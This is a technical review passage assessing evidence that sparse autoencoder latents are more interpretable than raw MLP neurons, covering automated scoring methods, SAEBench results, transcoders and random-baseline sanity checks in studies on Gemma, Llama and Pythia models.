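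1. Run the model on 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens each, record the unit's activation on every token, and rescale the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Show GPT-4 five of the twenty fragments with the highest activations, including the numbers, and ask it to explain when the unit fires.
3. Give only the explanation to a second model, GPT-3.5, and ask it to predict the activation on each token of ten new fragments, five that activate the unit strongly and five chosen at random.
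4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the unit's score.

Suppose a latent responds to apostrophes, and its activations on the six tokens of "The clerk's desk wasn't" are 0, 0, 8, 0, 0 and 4. Given the description "apostrophes", the second model might predict 10 for both "'s" and "'t" and 0 for the rest, and these predictions would have a correlation of 0.93 with the actual activations. Given "possessive 's", it would predict 10 for "'s" only, and the correlation would still be 0.88. The second description misses the activation on "'t", but the correlation falls only slightly because the stronger activation on "'s" dominates it.

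Real scores are much lower. The first five latents in one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries scored between −0.11 and 0.57. GPT-4 described the highest-scoring one as responding to the number 5 and, less strongly, to personal names and some nouns. So a unit can score well while responding to unrelated things, if the description lists them.

The scores also depend on which text fragments are used. If a neuron responds strongly to Korean and weakly to academic citations, the fragments that activate it most may all be in Korean, and "Korean text" will look like a good description. Cunningham and colleagues repeated their test with random fragments only. The scores fell, but the latents still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in early layers. However, ten fragments contain only 640 tokens, so a random sample will probably include no strong activation of a rare latent.

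A unit may score low because the language model wrote a poor description of it. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) point out in *Semantic Regexes* that descriptions in ordinary language can be vague and inconsistent. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) obtained better descriptions, including for MLP neurons, by having an agent propose competing explanations and test them on new prompts. The early comparisons measured how easily a language model could describe a unit in a single attempt.

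Some units are easier to describe by what they do to the output than by what activates them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found a latent in the language model Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple description. In the same layer, latents whose activations were hard to predict tended slightly to have effects that were easier to describe. A neuron with a clear effect but an obscure input pattern would also get a low score on a test of how well its activations can be predicted.

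### Latents and neurons in a one-layer transformer

Anthropic's study of a one-layer transformer became the main evidence that latents are more interpretable than neurons. Its choice of site was fair to the neurons because the SAE reconstructed the MLP hidden layer after the ReLU, where the neurons formed a privileged basis and both sets of units described the same vector. Of the 4,096 latents in the main dictionary, 168 never fired on 100 million examples and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million. Bricken and colleagues left both groups out of the comparison.

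Replacing the hidden layer with the SAE's reconstruction recovered 79 per cent of the loss, and 94.5 per cent with the largest dictionary, which had 131,072 latents. The neurons recover 100 per cent by definition, so the SAE has no advantage here, but the figures matter because latents that were easy to describe would still be a poor substitute for neurons if they captured little of what the layer does. The researchers consider the percentages overestimates. In informal experiments, they could reach similar percentages by training a new transformer with a small MLP.

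For the human comparison, one author rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. He saw examples from the whole range of each unit's activations, divided into intervals, and scored 412 intervals from 162 units. The score, with a maximum of 14, combined his confidence in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activations and the tokens that the unit made more likely. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that he couldn't form any hypothesis about what the unit represented. The difference is very large, but it rests on the judgement of a single rater who helped write the paper.

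The automated comparison covered many more units. Anthropic's model Claude wrote a description of each unit from 49 examples and then predicted its activations on 60 new ones, each nine tokens long. Half of the new examples came from across the unit's range of activation, which made the test harder than one based on the strongest examples. Claude predicted the activations of latents significantly better than those of neurons. In a second test, it used the same descriptions to judge which tokens a unit would make more likely. It was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The second test is valuable because the SAE's training did not use the output of the model being studied.

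The test oversampled active examples. When Bricken and colleagues reweighted the examples to match their frequency in ordinary text, many latents' scores fell close to zero, while neurons' scores changed less. They consider the reweighted score misleading. Latents typically fire on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so almost all the weight goes to text on which the right prediction is zero, and even a few false alarms give a good description a low score. The objection is reasonable, but it means that the size of the latents' lead depends on how the test samples text.

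The neurons were also much less sparse. On the random examples, the average neuron's activation was zero 54 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for the average latent, though the figure for latents is hard to reconcile with the much lower firing rates just given. A description of a neuron therefore had to account for many more activations, including weak ones that may have mattered little to the output. The study did not test whether the neurons would have scored better with those weak activations removed.

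### Checking that a latent is not just a neuron

An SAE could have scored highly by finding the few neurons that were already easy to interpret. Bricken and colleagues checked this for four latents, which responded to Arabic script, DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64, a way of writing binary data as text. For each latent, they looked for the neuron whose activity correlated most with it. The best match for the base64 latent had a correlation of only 0.18 and also responded to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. The best match for the Hebrew latent had a correlation of 0.1. They also searched the 20 examples that most strongly activated each neuron for Arabic script and found it in only one example across all the neurons.

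Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whom Anthropic invited to comment, trained an SAE on another one-layer model and examined the whole dictionary. About 4 per cent of the decoder directions could each be accounted for well by a single neuron, and another 4 per cent by between two and ten neurons. The remaining 92 per cent were spread over many neurons.

These checks rule out the simplest form of copying, but they don't show that a direction is meaningful. Randomly rotating the neurons would also produce latents that are spread over many neurons and closely match none of them. The case for the Arabic latent also depends on the other checks, especially how removing the latent changes the model's predictions.

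Bricken and colleagues also matched each latent with the most similar one from their second transformer, which they had trained from a different starting point. The median correlation between the activities of matched latents was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This suggests that latents are more reproducible than neurons, but each latent had about eight times as many possible matches as each neuron, which makes a close match easier to find.

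### A scrambled network with higher scores

A more revealing control tested whether latents reflect the text rather than anything the network has learned. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix of the trained transformer, which destroyed what it had learned but kept the distribution of weights. They then trained an SAE on the scrambled network. Many of the SAE's latents responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file". Most of the others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of familiar contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't find sensible interpretations of them.

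The latents from the trained network received better human ratings, but those from the scrambled network had a higher median automated activation score. A latent that fires on one token wherever it occurs is easy to describe, and the description predicts its activity almost perfectly. When Bricken and colleagues excluded such latents, the remaining ones from the trained network scored higher than those from the scrambled network, which scored about as well as neurons.

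The kind of score that ranked latents above neurons also ranked a scrambled network above a working one, so it can't by itself show that latents reveal what a network has learned. Later studies of random networks examined this problem further. The test on outputs did distinguish the two networks. For the scrambled one, Claude's guesses about which tokens a latent would make more likely were right only half the time, the rate expected by chance.

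### Residual-stream baselines

Cunningham and colleagues worked with multilayer models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and mainly with the residual stream. They scored 150 units from each of several sets of directions in Pythia-70M:

- the latents of an SAE with twice as many latents as dimensions;
- the coordinates of the residual stream;
- random directions;
- the directions found by principal component analysis;
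- the directions found by independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the data are as far from a normal distribution as possible.

The latents scored far higher than everything else in the early layers, but they were only comparable to ICA in layer 4 and barely ahead in the last layer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that SAEs may work less well in later layers, or that the latents there are harder to describe from their inputs because they have more to do with the output.

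The coordinates of the residual stream were no more interpretable than random directions, as expected for a site without a privileged basis. That SAE features outscored those coordinates is therefore little evidence about how they compare with neurons. ICA was the stronger baseline. Like an SAE, it learns its directions from the data, but it can't learn more directions than the residual stream has dimensions.

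The extra directions did not account for the high scores. SAEs with fewer latents than dimensions scored about as well on average as larger ones, although they reconstructed the activations less accurately. The high scores are therefore compatible with superposition but could also occur without it.

Cunningham and colleagues accounted for sparsity when they compared SAEs with principal components and ICA. An SAE latent with a negative offset fires only when the activation extends far enough in its direction, while a principal component is active on half of the space. They therefore kept only the K strongest principal components or ICA directions on each input, with K equal to the average number of active latents in an SAE. This closed only a small part of the gap between these methods and SAEs.

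SAEs applied to MLP neurons had mixed success. Many latents were more interpretable than neurons, but many others never fired. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score. Outside the early layers, the comparison could therefore involve fewer usable latents than neurons.

Cunningham and colleagues also ran one experiment that didn't rely on descriptions. They gave Pythia-410M sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to ___" to complete with the right name, and changed its residual stream to make it answer as if the sentence had named someone else. They needed to change fewer SAE latents than principal components to get the same effect. An SAE trained without a sparsity penalty had no such advantage, which is good evidence that sparsity helped to isolate this behaviour. The experiment didn't test MLP neurons, so it doesn't show that latents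 would have done better than them.

### Keeping only the strongest neurons

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and used a similar automated method to describe the latents in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Paulo and colleagues made the scoring efficient enough for millions of latents and compared latents with neurons after removing the weaker neuron activations.

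They replaced the prediction of exact activations with two simpler tests. In detection, a language model uses a description of the unit to predict whether a passage activates it. In fuzzing, some of the passage's tokens are marked, and the model predicts whether the unit activates on those tokens. Random guessing scores about 0.5 on either test. They scored each unit on 100 passages that activated it, spread evenly over weak and strong activations, and 100 that did not.

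The tests can give different results for the same latent. Llama 3.1 70B, which wrote the descriptions, associated one latent with verbs that link a subject to further information. This latent scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. Its description was specific enough for the scoring model to recognise a correctly marked "is", but too vague for it to predict which passages would activate the latent.

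 The median scores were as follows:

| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Random descriptions | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Latents of a randomly initialised SAE | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 9B: 131,000 latents | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B: 16,000 latents | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B: top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B: top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: 262,000 latents, residual stream | 0.81 | 0.83 |
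| Llama 3.1 8B: 262,000 latents, MLP output | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: top 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Keeping 32 neurons instead of 256 raised the neurons' scores slightly, but the latents remained well ahead. The larger Gemma SAE had an L0 between 30 and 66, depending on the layer, so the top 32 neurons were about as sparse or sparser. This kind of sparsity therefore doesn't explain the latents' lead. The two groups' scores still overlapped in Gemma, where a quarter of the neurons scored at least 0.70 on fuzzing and a quarter of the latents scored 0.67 or less.

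Even at equal L0, the units in a smaller set fire more often on average. With 50 of 131,000 latents active at a time, the average latent fires on about one token in 2,600. If a layer has 16,000 neurons and 32 are kept for each token, the average neuron fires on one token in 500. The average neuron is therefore active on about five times as much text, and its description has to be correspondingly broader. This is a disadvantage of having fewer units, and a narrower dictionary would have it too when compared with a wider one.

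Choosing the top neurons by activation may also select the wrong ones. An SAE's decoder directions usually all have length 1, so a latent's activation measures the size of its contribution. A neuron's contribution also depends on the length of its column in W_out, so a neuron with a small activation and a long column can affect the output more than one in the top 32. Ranking neurons by activation times column length would correct for this.

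Paulo and colleagues describe their baseline as "the neurons of that model". If these are neurons in the MLP hidden layer, they form a privileged basis, but the SAEs in the comparison reconstructed the residual stream or the MLP output. Part of the difference between the neurons and the SAE latents could then come from where in the model each was taken.

| Study | Vector the SAE reconstructed | Baseline | Baseline limited to a similar L0? |
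|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | MLP hidden layer | Neurons of the same layer | No |
| Cunningham and colleagues, main test | Residual stream | Residual-stream coordinates and random directions | No |
| Cunningham and colleagues, main test | Residual stream | Principal components and ICA | Yes, in a separate control |
| Paulo and colleagues | Residual stream or MLP output | Top 32 or 256 neurons | Yes, approximately, with 32 |

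The result soon became a standard argument for learned dictionaries. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, cite it as showing that latents do much better than neurons even when only the most active neurons are counted. They also compared two kinds of dictionary on Pythia-160M, with 32 latents active. Transcoder latents scored 85.4 per cent on fuzzing and SAE latents scored 74.6 per cent. That gap is nearly as wide as the one between latents and the top 32 neurons in Gemma, so a low score for one decomposition of an MLP is weak evidence about how well others could score.

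By the end of 2024, human ratings and several automated tests had provided good evidence that a typical latent is easier to describe than a typical neuron. The evidence that latents match the model's computation more closely was much weaker. It came mainly from interventions on selected latents, which were not repeated on neurons, and from Claude predicting the outputs of latents better than those of neurons. These studies also had not shown that latents were more useful than neurons for a practical task. Researchers began to examine that question when they tested raw neurons on a benchmark built for SAEs.

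## Raw neurons scored on a benchmark built for sparse autoencoders

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) combined eight tests into a standard benchmark for SAEs and ran it on more than 200 of them. These SAEs reconstructed the residual stream, so one baseline used residual-stream coordinates. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) ran the same tests on MLP neurons, which have a special status that residual-stream coordinates lack.

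### Keys and values

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) describes each neuron in an MLP block as a memory with a key and a value. The key, a row of W_in, determines which inputs activate the neuron, and the value, a column of W_out, is the direction the neuron adds to the residual stream.

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" reports a study in which annotators read the 25 texts that most strongly activated each of 160 neurons in a 16-layer language model. They found at least one pattern for every neuron. One neuron responded to text about television shows, another to phrases ending in a time range. But a pattern had to appear in only three of the 25 texts, and the average neuron had 3.6 patterns, so the neurons could still be polysemantic. A typical input also activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the 4,096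 neurons in a layer.

To score an SAE, SAEBench needs an encoder, a decoder and a direction for each latent. In an MLP block, the part up to the nonlinearity serves as the encoder, W_out is the decoder, and the values are the dictionary of directions. Ye and colleagues could therefore score the block as if it were an SAE, without training anything. Strictly speaking, the block takes the place of a transcoder, because it maps the block's input to its output.

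They tested the full set of neurons and a version that keeps only the ten largest activations on each token, ignoring sign. To correct for the different lengths of the value vectors, they also tried rescaling them to length 1 and multiplying the activations by the original lengths. This hardly changed the scores. However, the paper's formula selects the top ten after rescaling, while its appendix describes rescaling only in the decoder. The top ten explain the same variance with or without rescaling, so both versions probably kept the same neurons. The value vectors have similar lengths anyway.

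### The tests

Karvonen and colleagues' automated interpretability test closely follows Paulo and colleagues' detection test. It uses 14 new texts for each unit: ten random texts, the two that activate the unit most strongly, and two from a sample weighted towards strong activations. The score is the share of correct predictions.

Sparse probing uses 35 classification tasks, such as identifying the language of a text or the profession of the person in a biography. For each task, SAEBench selects the units whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples and trains a classifier on those units alone. Ye and colleagues' main results use five units.

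The absorption test uses words' first letters. It identifies the main units for a letter and measures how much they contribute along the direction that a supervised classifier uses for that letter. A lower absorption score is better. If the main units contribute 3 and other units contribute 1, the score is 1/4.

Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two concepts, such as profession and gender, because they always went together in its training data. SAEBench sets the units most associated with gender to zero and checks whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions:

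score = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before).

If accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.67 and an unbiased classifier reaches 0.95, the score is 0.07/0.35 = 0.20. Ye and colleagues removed 20 units.

RAVEL tests whether one fact can change without affecting others. It copies the activations of selected units from the word "Tokyo" to the word "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The cause score measures how often the intended fact changes, and the isolation score measures how often the other facts stay the same.

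### Scores for two models

Layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B has 9,216 neurons. Ye and colleagues compared them with a publicly released SAE and transcoder, each with 16,384 latents, and with the neurons of a randomly initialised network.

| Measure | SAE | Transcoder | All neurons | Top 10 neurons | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.699 | 0.637 | 1.000 | 0.160 | 1.000 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
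| Sparse probing | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL isolation | 0.985 | 0.940 | 0.952 | 0.943 | – |
| RAVEL cause | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.009 | – |

The neurons explain all the variance by definition. The SAE leads the full set of neurons by 0.072 in automated interpretability, but keeping only the top ten neurons reduces its lead to 0.010. Ye and colleagues call the SAEs' improvement "observable but minimal", though how small it looks depends partly on the baseline. The SAE scores 0.103 above a random network, while the full set of neurons scores only 0.031 above it. The study gives no score for the top ten neurons of a random network, so we don't know how much of the 0.772 scored by the trained network's top ten comes from sparsity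 alone.

In sparse probing, the SAE scores slightly higher than the full set of neurons and much higher than the top ten neurons, which score lower than the random network's neurons. Discarding all but ten activations evidently removes information that the classifiers need.

The neurons' near-perfect absorption scores are less impressive than they look, because the neurons had no sparsity training to cause absorption. The random network also scores much better than the SAE, so a low absorption score does not mean that the units represent letters well.

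The SAE's relative lead is largest on spurious correlation removal, where it scores about four times as high as the neurons. We would expect this if the SAE concentrates information about gender in a few latents while the layer spreads it over many neurons. The test may also put the top ten neurons at a disadvantage, because SAEBench normally adds the reconstruction error back after removing units. If Ye and colleagues kept that step, the classifier still had access to the part of the activation that the top ten neurons miss, including any information about gender in it.

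The test itself is doubtful, though. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked it on artificial data with known features. With ten latents removed, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 50 or more removed, better dictionaries tended to score worse. Chanin, who also helped create SAEBench, recommends against using the test. Ye and colleagues also found its scores unstable and treat them as supplementary.

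They give more weight to RAVEL because its results were consistent across models. But the cause scores are all close to zero, meaning that the interventions almost never changed the intended fact. High isolation scores therefore mean little here, because an intervention that does nothing also leaves every other fact unchanged. (The paper's table marks a lower cause score as better, which contradicts the paper's definition.) In Chanin's tests, a residual-stream SAE for the same model had a cause score of 0.676. The interventions probably failed because one MLP block adds too little to the information about Paris already in the residual stream. These RAVEL results are therefore weak evidence about whether neurons or latents are better for this purpose.

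The results for layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B are similar. The SAE has 32,000 latents and explains 59 per cent of the variance, compared with 24 per cent for the top ten neurons. Its automated interpretability score is 0.817, compared with 0.807 for the top ten, 0.751 for all neurons and 0.656 for the random network. In sparse probing, the SAE and the full set of neurons score almost the same, at 0.879 and 0.876, while the top ten score 0.832. The SAE again scores highest in spurious correlation removal, at 0.219 compared with 0.048 for all neurons, and again has the worst absorption score, 0.097.

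### Two hundred units inspected by hand

Ye and colleagues also had a human annotator examine units from layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B. They sampled 50 from each method, shuffled them and hid which method each came from. For each unit, the annotator saw the ten texts that activated it most strongly and decided whether it responded to a superficial pattern such as a particular word, to a broader concept, or to nothing recognisable.

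| Units | Superficial | Conceptual | Uninterpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Top 10 neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE latents | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder latents | 16 | 11 | 23 |

One neuron responded to text about coasts, and one SAE latent responded to names of countries and regions. The annotator could not make sense of most units, including 70 per cent of the SAE latents. The transcoder had the most interpretable units, although many of them responded only to superficial patterns.

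The main weakness is that there was only one annotator, who was also an author of the paper. The samples are also small. With 50 units per method and about 30 per cent of them interpretable, two equally good methods could easily differ by as many as nine interpretable units. The inspection therefore could not have detected a moderate advantage for the SAE, though the transcoder's lead of 13 units over the full set of neurons is probably real.

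The inspection was also only partly blind. In a second task with the same units, the annotator guessed which method each one came from and correctly identified 86 per cent of those from the full set of neurons, where random guessing would give about 25 per cent. The annotator had noticed that these neurons tended to have small activations that varied a lot. For the other three methods, the guesses were right between 13 and 28 per cent of the time. The comparison between the SAE and the top ten neurons is more trustworthy because the annotator could not tell them apart.

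### What ten neurons leave out

If we keep only ten neurons per token, language models can describe them almost as well as they describe SAE latents. But those ten activations explain 16 per cent of the variance of the block's output, while the SAE explains 70 per cent. Keeping all the neurons accounts for all of the variance, but the descriptions become less accurate. When Ye and colleagues tried numbers in between, keeping more neurons tended to improve sparse probing and lower the automated interpretability score.

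The neurons can thus nearly match the SAE's readability or exceed its fidelity, but the study reports no setting at which they do both. The SAE's main advantage over neurons seems to be a better reconstruction from relatively few active units, rather than units that are much easier to read. Better reconstruction still matters, because readable units explain little of a layer if they capture little of what the layer does.

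The comparison isn't quite fair, because the SAEs have an average L0 of about 100, ten times as many active units as the top ten neurons. Some of the gap in explained variance must come from that difference. Keeping the top 100 neurons would reconstruct more and better show how much the SAEs gain from their learned directions.

The neurons' lower L0 may also have helped them in the readability test, by making each neuron active less often and so easier to describe. When ten of 9,216 neurons are kept, the average neuron is active on about one token in 920, compared with about one in 160 for the average latent when 100 of 16,384 are active. Matching the latents' rate would mean keeping about 56 neurons, and their interpretability score would then probably be lower than 0.772.

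### Whether the differences are larger than the noise

Ye and colleagues report the SAE's interpretability score as 0.782 ± 0.274 and describe the range as two standard errors of the mean. An error that large would make all the differences in that row meaningless, but it is hard to reconcile with the benchmark's design. Scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so two standard errors are at most 0.032 for an average over 1,000 units, SAEBench's default. The range more likely shows how much individual units differ, so it is a poor reason to conclude that SAEs and neurons are equally interpretable.

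Chanin measured the noise more directly by running each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. To be reliable, a difference between two single runs should be at least 0.016 for automated interpretability and 0.012 for sparse probing with five units. By this standard, the SAE's interpretability lead over the full set of neurons is real in both Gemma and Llama, but its 0.010 lead over the top ten could be noise in both models. The top ten are clearly worse at sparse probing. However, these thresholds come from a residual-stream SAE with about 65,000 latents, and they don't include variation from retraining the SAE.

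Even a precise interpretability score can be misleading, because scores for sparse and dense units are not on quite the same scale. Suppose a unit fires so rarely that none of the ten random texts activates it. A language model that ignored the description and answered "inactive" for all 14 texts would be right ten times, for a score of 0.71. The same strategy would fail for a neuron that fires on most texts.

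The active texts are also mostly examples of strong activation, so a description can get weak activations wrong and still score well. This may be one reason the top neurons score so close to the SAE here, whereas Paulo and colleagues, who sampled weak and strong activations evenly, found that latents scored well above neurons.

### Larger dictionaries and a better site

Defenders of SAEs could object that Ye and colleagues tested only small, ready-made dictionaries. The Gemma SAE, for example, has fewer than two latents per neuron. When Karvonen and colleagues increased the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000, automated interpretability generally improved, but absorption worsened for every design and spurious correlation removal worsened for most. The Matryoshka SAE was the exception, with absorption worsening only slightly and removal generally improving. A wider SAE would probably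 extend its lead over neurons in automated interpretability, but not on every test.

Having more neurons doesn't seem to bring the same benefit. Ye and colleagues compared Pythia models whose MLP layers had between 2,048 and 20,480 neurons. The widest scored slightly lower in automated interpretability than the narrowest, 0.693 against 0.727. The models also differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence about width.

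A more serious objection is that the SAEs reconstructed the MLP output, while the neurons are coordinates of the hidden layer. In Gemma, W_out compresses 9,216 activations into 2,304 numbers, so different hidden vectors can produce the same output. An SAE has to infer from the output alone which directions went into the sum, whereas the neurons, like transcoder latents, are computed from the block's input.

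In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) studied a small language model whose MLP layers have 8,192 neurons, only eight of which can be active on each token. Since the block's output is always a sum of at most eight known vectors, they could check whether a learned dictionary found them. They trained an SAE and a transcoder with as many latents as the layer has neurons and the same sparsity. The average cosine between a neuron's value vector and the most similar decoder direction was 0.465 for the SAE and 0.709 for the transcoder. Yet the SAE's normalised reconstruction error was 0.038. An SAE trained on the MLP output can therefore reconstruct it well and still miss many of the directions that produced it.

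The same study suggests that neurons can score higher than the top ten in an ordinary model do. The sparse model's neurons scored 0.866 in automated interpretability, compared with 0.667 for those of an equally wide model without the limit. That test used equal numbers of active and inactive texts, so these scores aren't directly comparable with Ye and colleagues'. The sparse model was also trained to work with eight active neurons, whereas in Gemma the reconstruction leaves out the other neurons' contributions.

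The transcoder is therefore a fairer competitor for Gemma's neurons than the SAE. It outscored the top ten by 0.018 in automated interpretability and by 0.086 in sparse probing, explained four times as much variance, and did best in the manual inspection. Most of its latents have no close match among the neurons, so these scores don't mean that it had rediscovered them. Transcoders also avoid a practical difficulty with SAEs. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an SAE latent typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, which makes it hard to trace what caused the latent to fire.

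Ye and colleagues did not test an SAE trained on the hidden layer. Bricken and colleagues compared latents and neurons for the same vector in a one-layer transformer, and the latents had a much larger advantage in human ratings. The two studies also used different models and rating methods, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to where the SAE was trained.

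## Random dictionaries and random networks as baselines

A high benchmark score is informative only if a system that has learned nothing would score much lower. In Ye and colleagues' comparison, a random network's neurons scored almost as well in automated interpretability as the trained network's, so a high score on this measure is not evidence that a network has learned anything.

Learning can occur in the language model's weights, the SAE's encoder and the SAE's decoder. Shi and colleagues sort random baselines by where each one removes learning. An SAE trained on a random transformer tests whether a score depends on anything the language model learned. An SAE applied to a trained transformer, but with some of its own weights frozen at random values, tests whether the score depends on what the SAE learned.

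Suppose a dictionary would score 0.9 whether or not it had found the network's features. A score of 0.9 is then not evidence either way, so a tie with a random baseline doesn't show that the dictionary missed the features.

### Good reconstructions from the wrong directions

On artificial data we can check directly whether a dictionary is right. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as the true features. Each data point is a sum

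x = b₁c₁f₁ + b₂c₂f₂ + … + b₃₂₀₀c₃₂₀₀f₃₂₀₀,

where fᵢ is the direction of feature i, bᵢ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and cᵢ is a strength that varies around 1. About 20 features are present at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, to match. A feature counts as recovered if some decoder direction has a cosine above 0.8 with it.

When all features were equally frequent, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. The BatchTopK SAE recovered 3, while the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent.

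A dictionary can reconstruct well without the right directions, as a rough calculation shows. For any vector in 100 dimensions, the closest of 3,200 random directions has a cosine of about 0.35 with it. Subtracting the vector's component along that direction removes 0.35², or about 12 per cent, of its squared length. If we repeat this 20 times, treating each remainder as a fresh random vector, about 0.88²⁰ = 8 per cent is left. A random dictionary with 20 active latents could therefore explain around 90 per cent of the variance if its encoder searched this carefully. An SAE's encoder doesn't search step by step and would do worse, but an explained variance of 0.67 doesn't show that it has found the true features.

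The researchers attribute TopK's success to its stricter limit. The number of features present varies between data points, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. A BatchTopK or JumpReLU SAE only has to average 20 active latents, so it can use more on inputs that its dictionary handles badly. A TopK SAE uses 20 for every input, which makes training less likely to end with a different dictionary. Equal frequencies also help, because every feature appears in one data point in 160 and none is too rare to learn. The explanation is plausible, but no experiment in the paper tests it in isolation.

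The second dataset was more realistic. Feature frequencies ranged from about one data point in 16 to one in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features, and the other three recovered between 7 and 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

These percentages give equal weight to rare and common features. Under this frequency distribution, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all occurrences, and the most common 43 per cent for almost 99 per cent. So a TopK SAE that recovered only the most common features would miss very little of a typical data point. It would still be a poor tool for finding something rare, which is often what people want an SAE for.

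The artificial data also have unusually few dimensions for the features they contain. A rule of thumb from compressed sensing is that recovering K active features out of N takes on the order of K log(N/K) dimensions. For 20 active features out of 3,200, that is about 101 dimensions, and the data have 100. For the SAEs that the same researchers trained on Gemma, the rule gives about 980, and the residual stream has 2,304. TopK's near-perfect result on equally frequent features shows that the test is still possible.

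TopK also did best when the researchers ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, where features are correlated. With 100 active latents, the average cosine between a true feature and its nearest latent was 0.83 for TopK and 0.38 for Matryoshka. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own results on that benchmark, however, Matryoshka SAEs learned the best latents. The ranking evidently depends on the training settings or on how one measures recovery, so I would not choose an SAE design based on either result.

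### SAEs with frozen parts

In a language model nobody has the list of true features. The researchers therefore trained ordinary SAEs alongside three handicapped versions:

- In the fixed-decoder version, the decoder directions keep their random starting values, and training adjusts only the encoder.
- In the fixed-encoder version, the encoder weights keep their random starting values, and training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder.
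- In the soft-frozen version, training can adjust everything, but each decoder direction has to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.

They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens, using the residual stream at layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents, and at layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, with 131,072. The paper's main claim is that the handicapped versions match ordinary SAEs: they score 0.87 against 0.90 in automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 in sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 in causal editing on the RAVEL test. Their reconstructions explain 0.79 of the variance, against 0.85 for ordinary SAEs.

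No single baseline achieves all of these scores. The 0.69 in probing belongs to the fixed decoder, while the 0.73 in editing and the 0.79 in reconstruction belong to the soft-frozen one. The full results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160, look less like a tie:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
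| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Fixed decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Fixed encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE edits as well as the trained one and reconstructs nearly as well, but it is clearly worse at probing, especially with five latents. The fixed decoder does well at probing but badly at everything else.

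With three training runs per SAE, the fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 in probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 in causal editing. The remaining 19 comparisons don't show that the two versions are equal, since three runs can detect only fairly large differences. "Match" is therefore too strong a word. But the gaps are small for SAEs with so much of their learning disabled, and anyone who saw only the fixed decoder's probing score would take it for a normal SAE.

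The editing scores should be compared with 0.5, because each is the average of RAVEL's cause and isolation scores, and an edit that changed nothing would still get about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma, the trained BatchTopK SAE scores 0.512 and the baselines score between 0.491 and 0.509. In Llama, the trained SAE scores 0.533. Edits with any of these SAEs probably changed little, so the ties in these two cases are uninformative. At layer 12 of Gemma, the trained SAE scores 0.22 above 0.5, the fixed encoder 0.14 and the fixed decoder only 0.05. Only the soft-frozen SAE scores close to the trained one.

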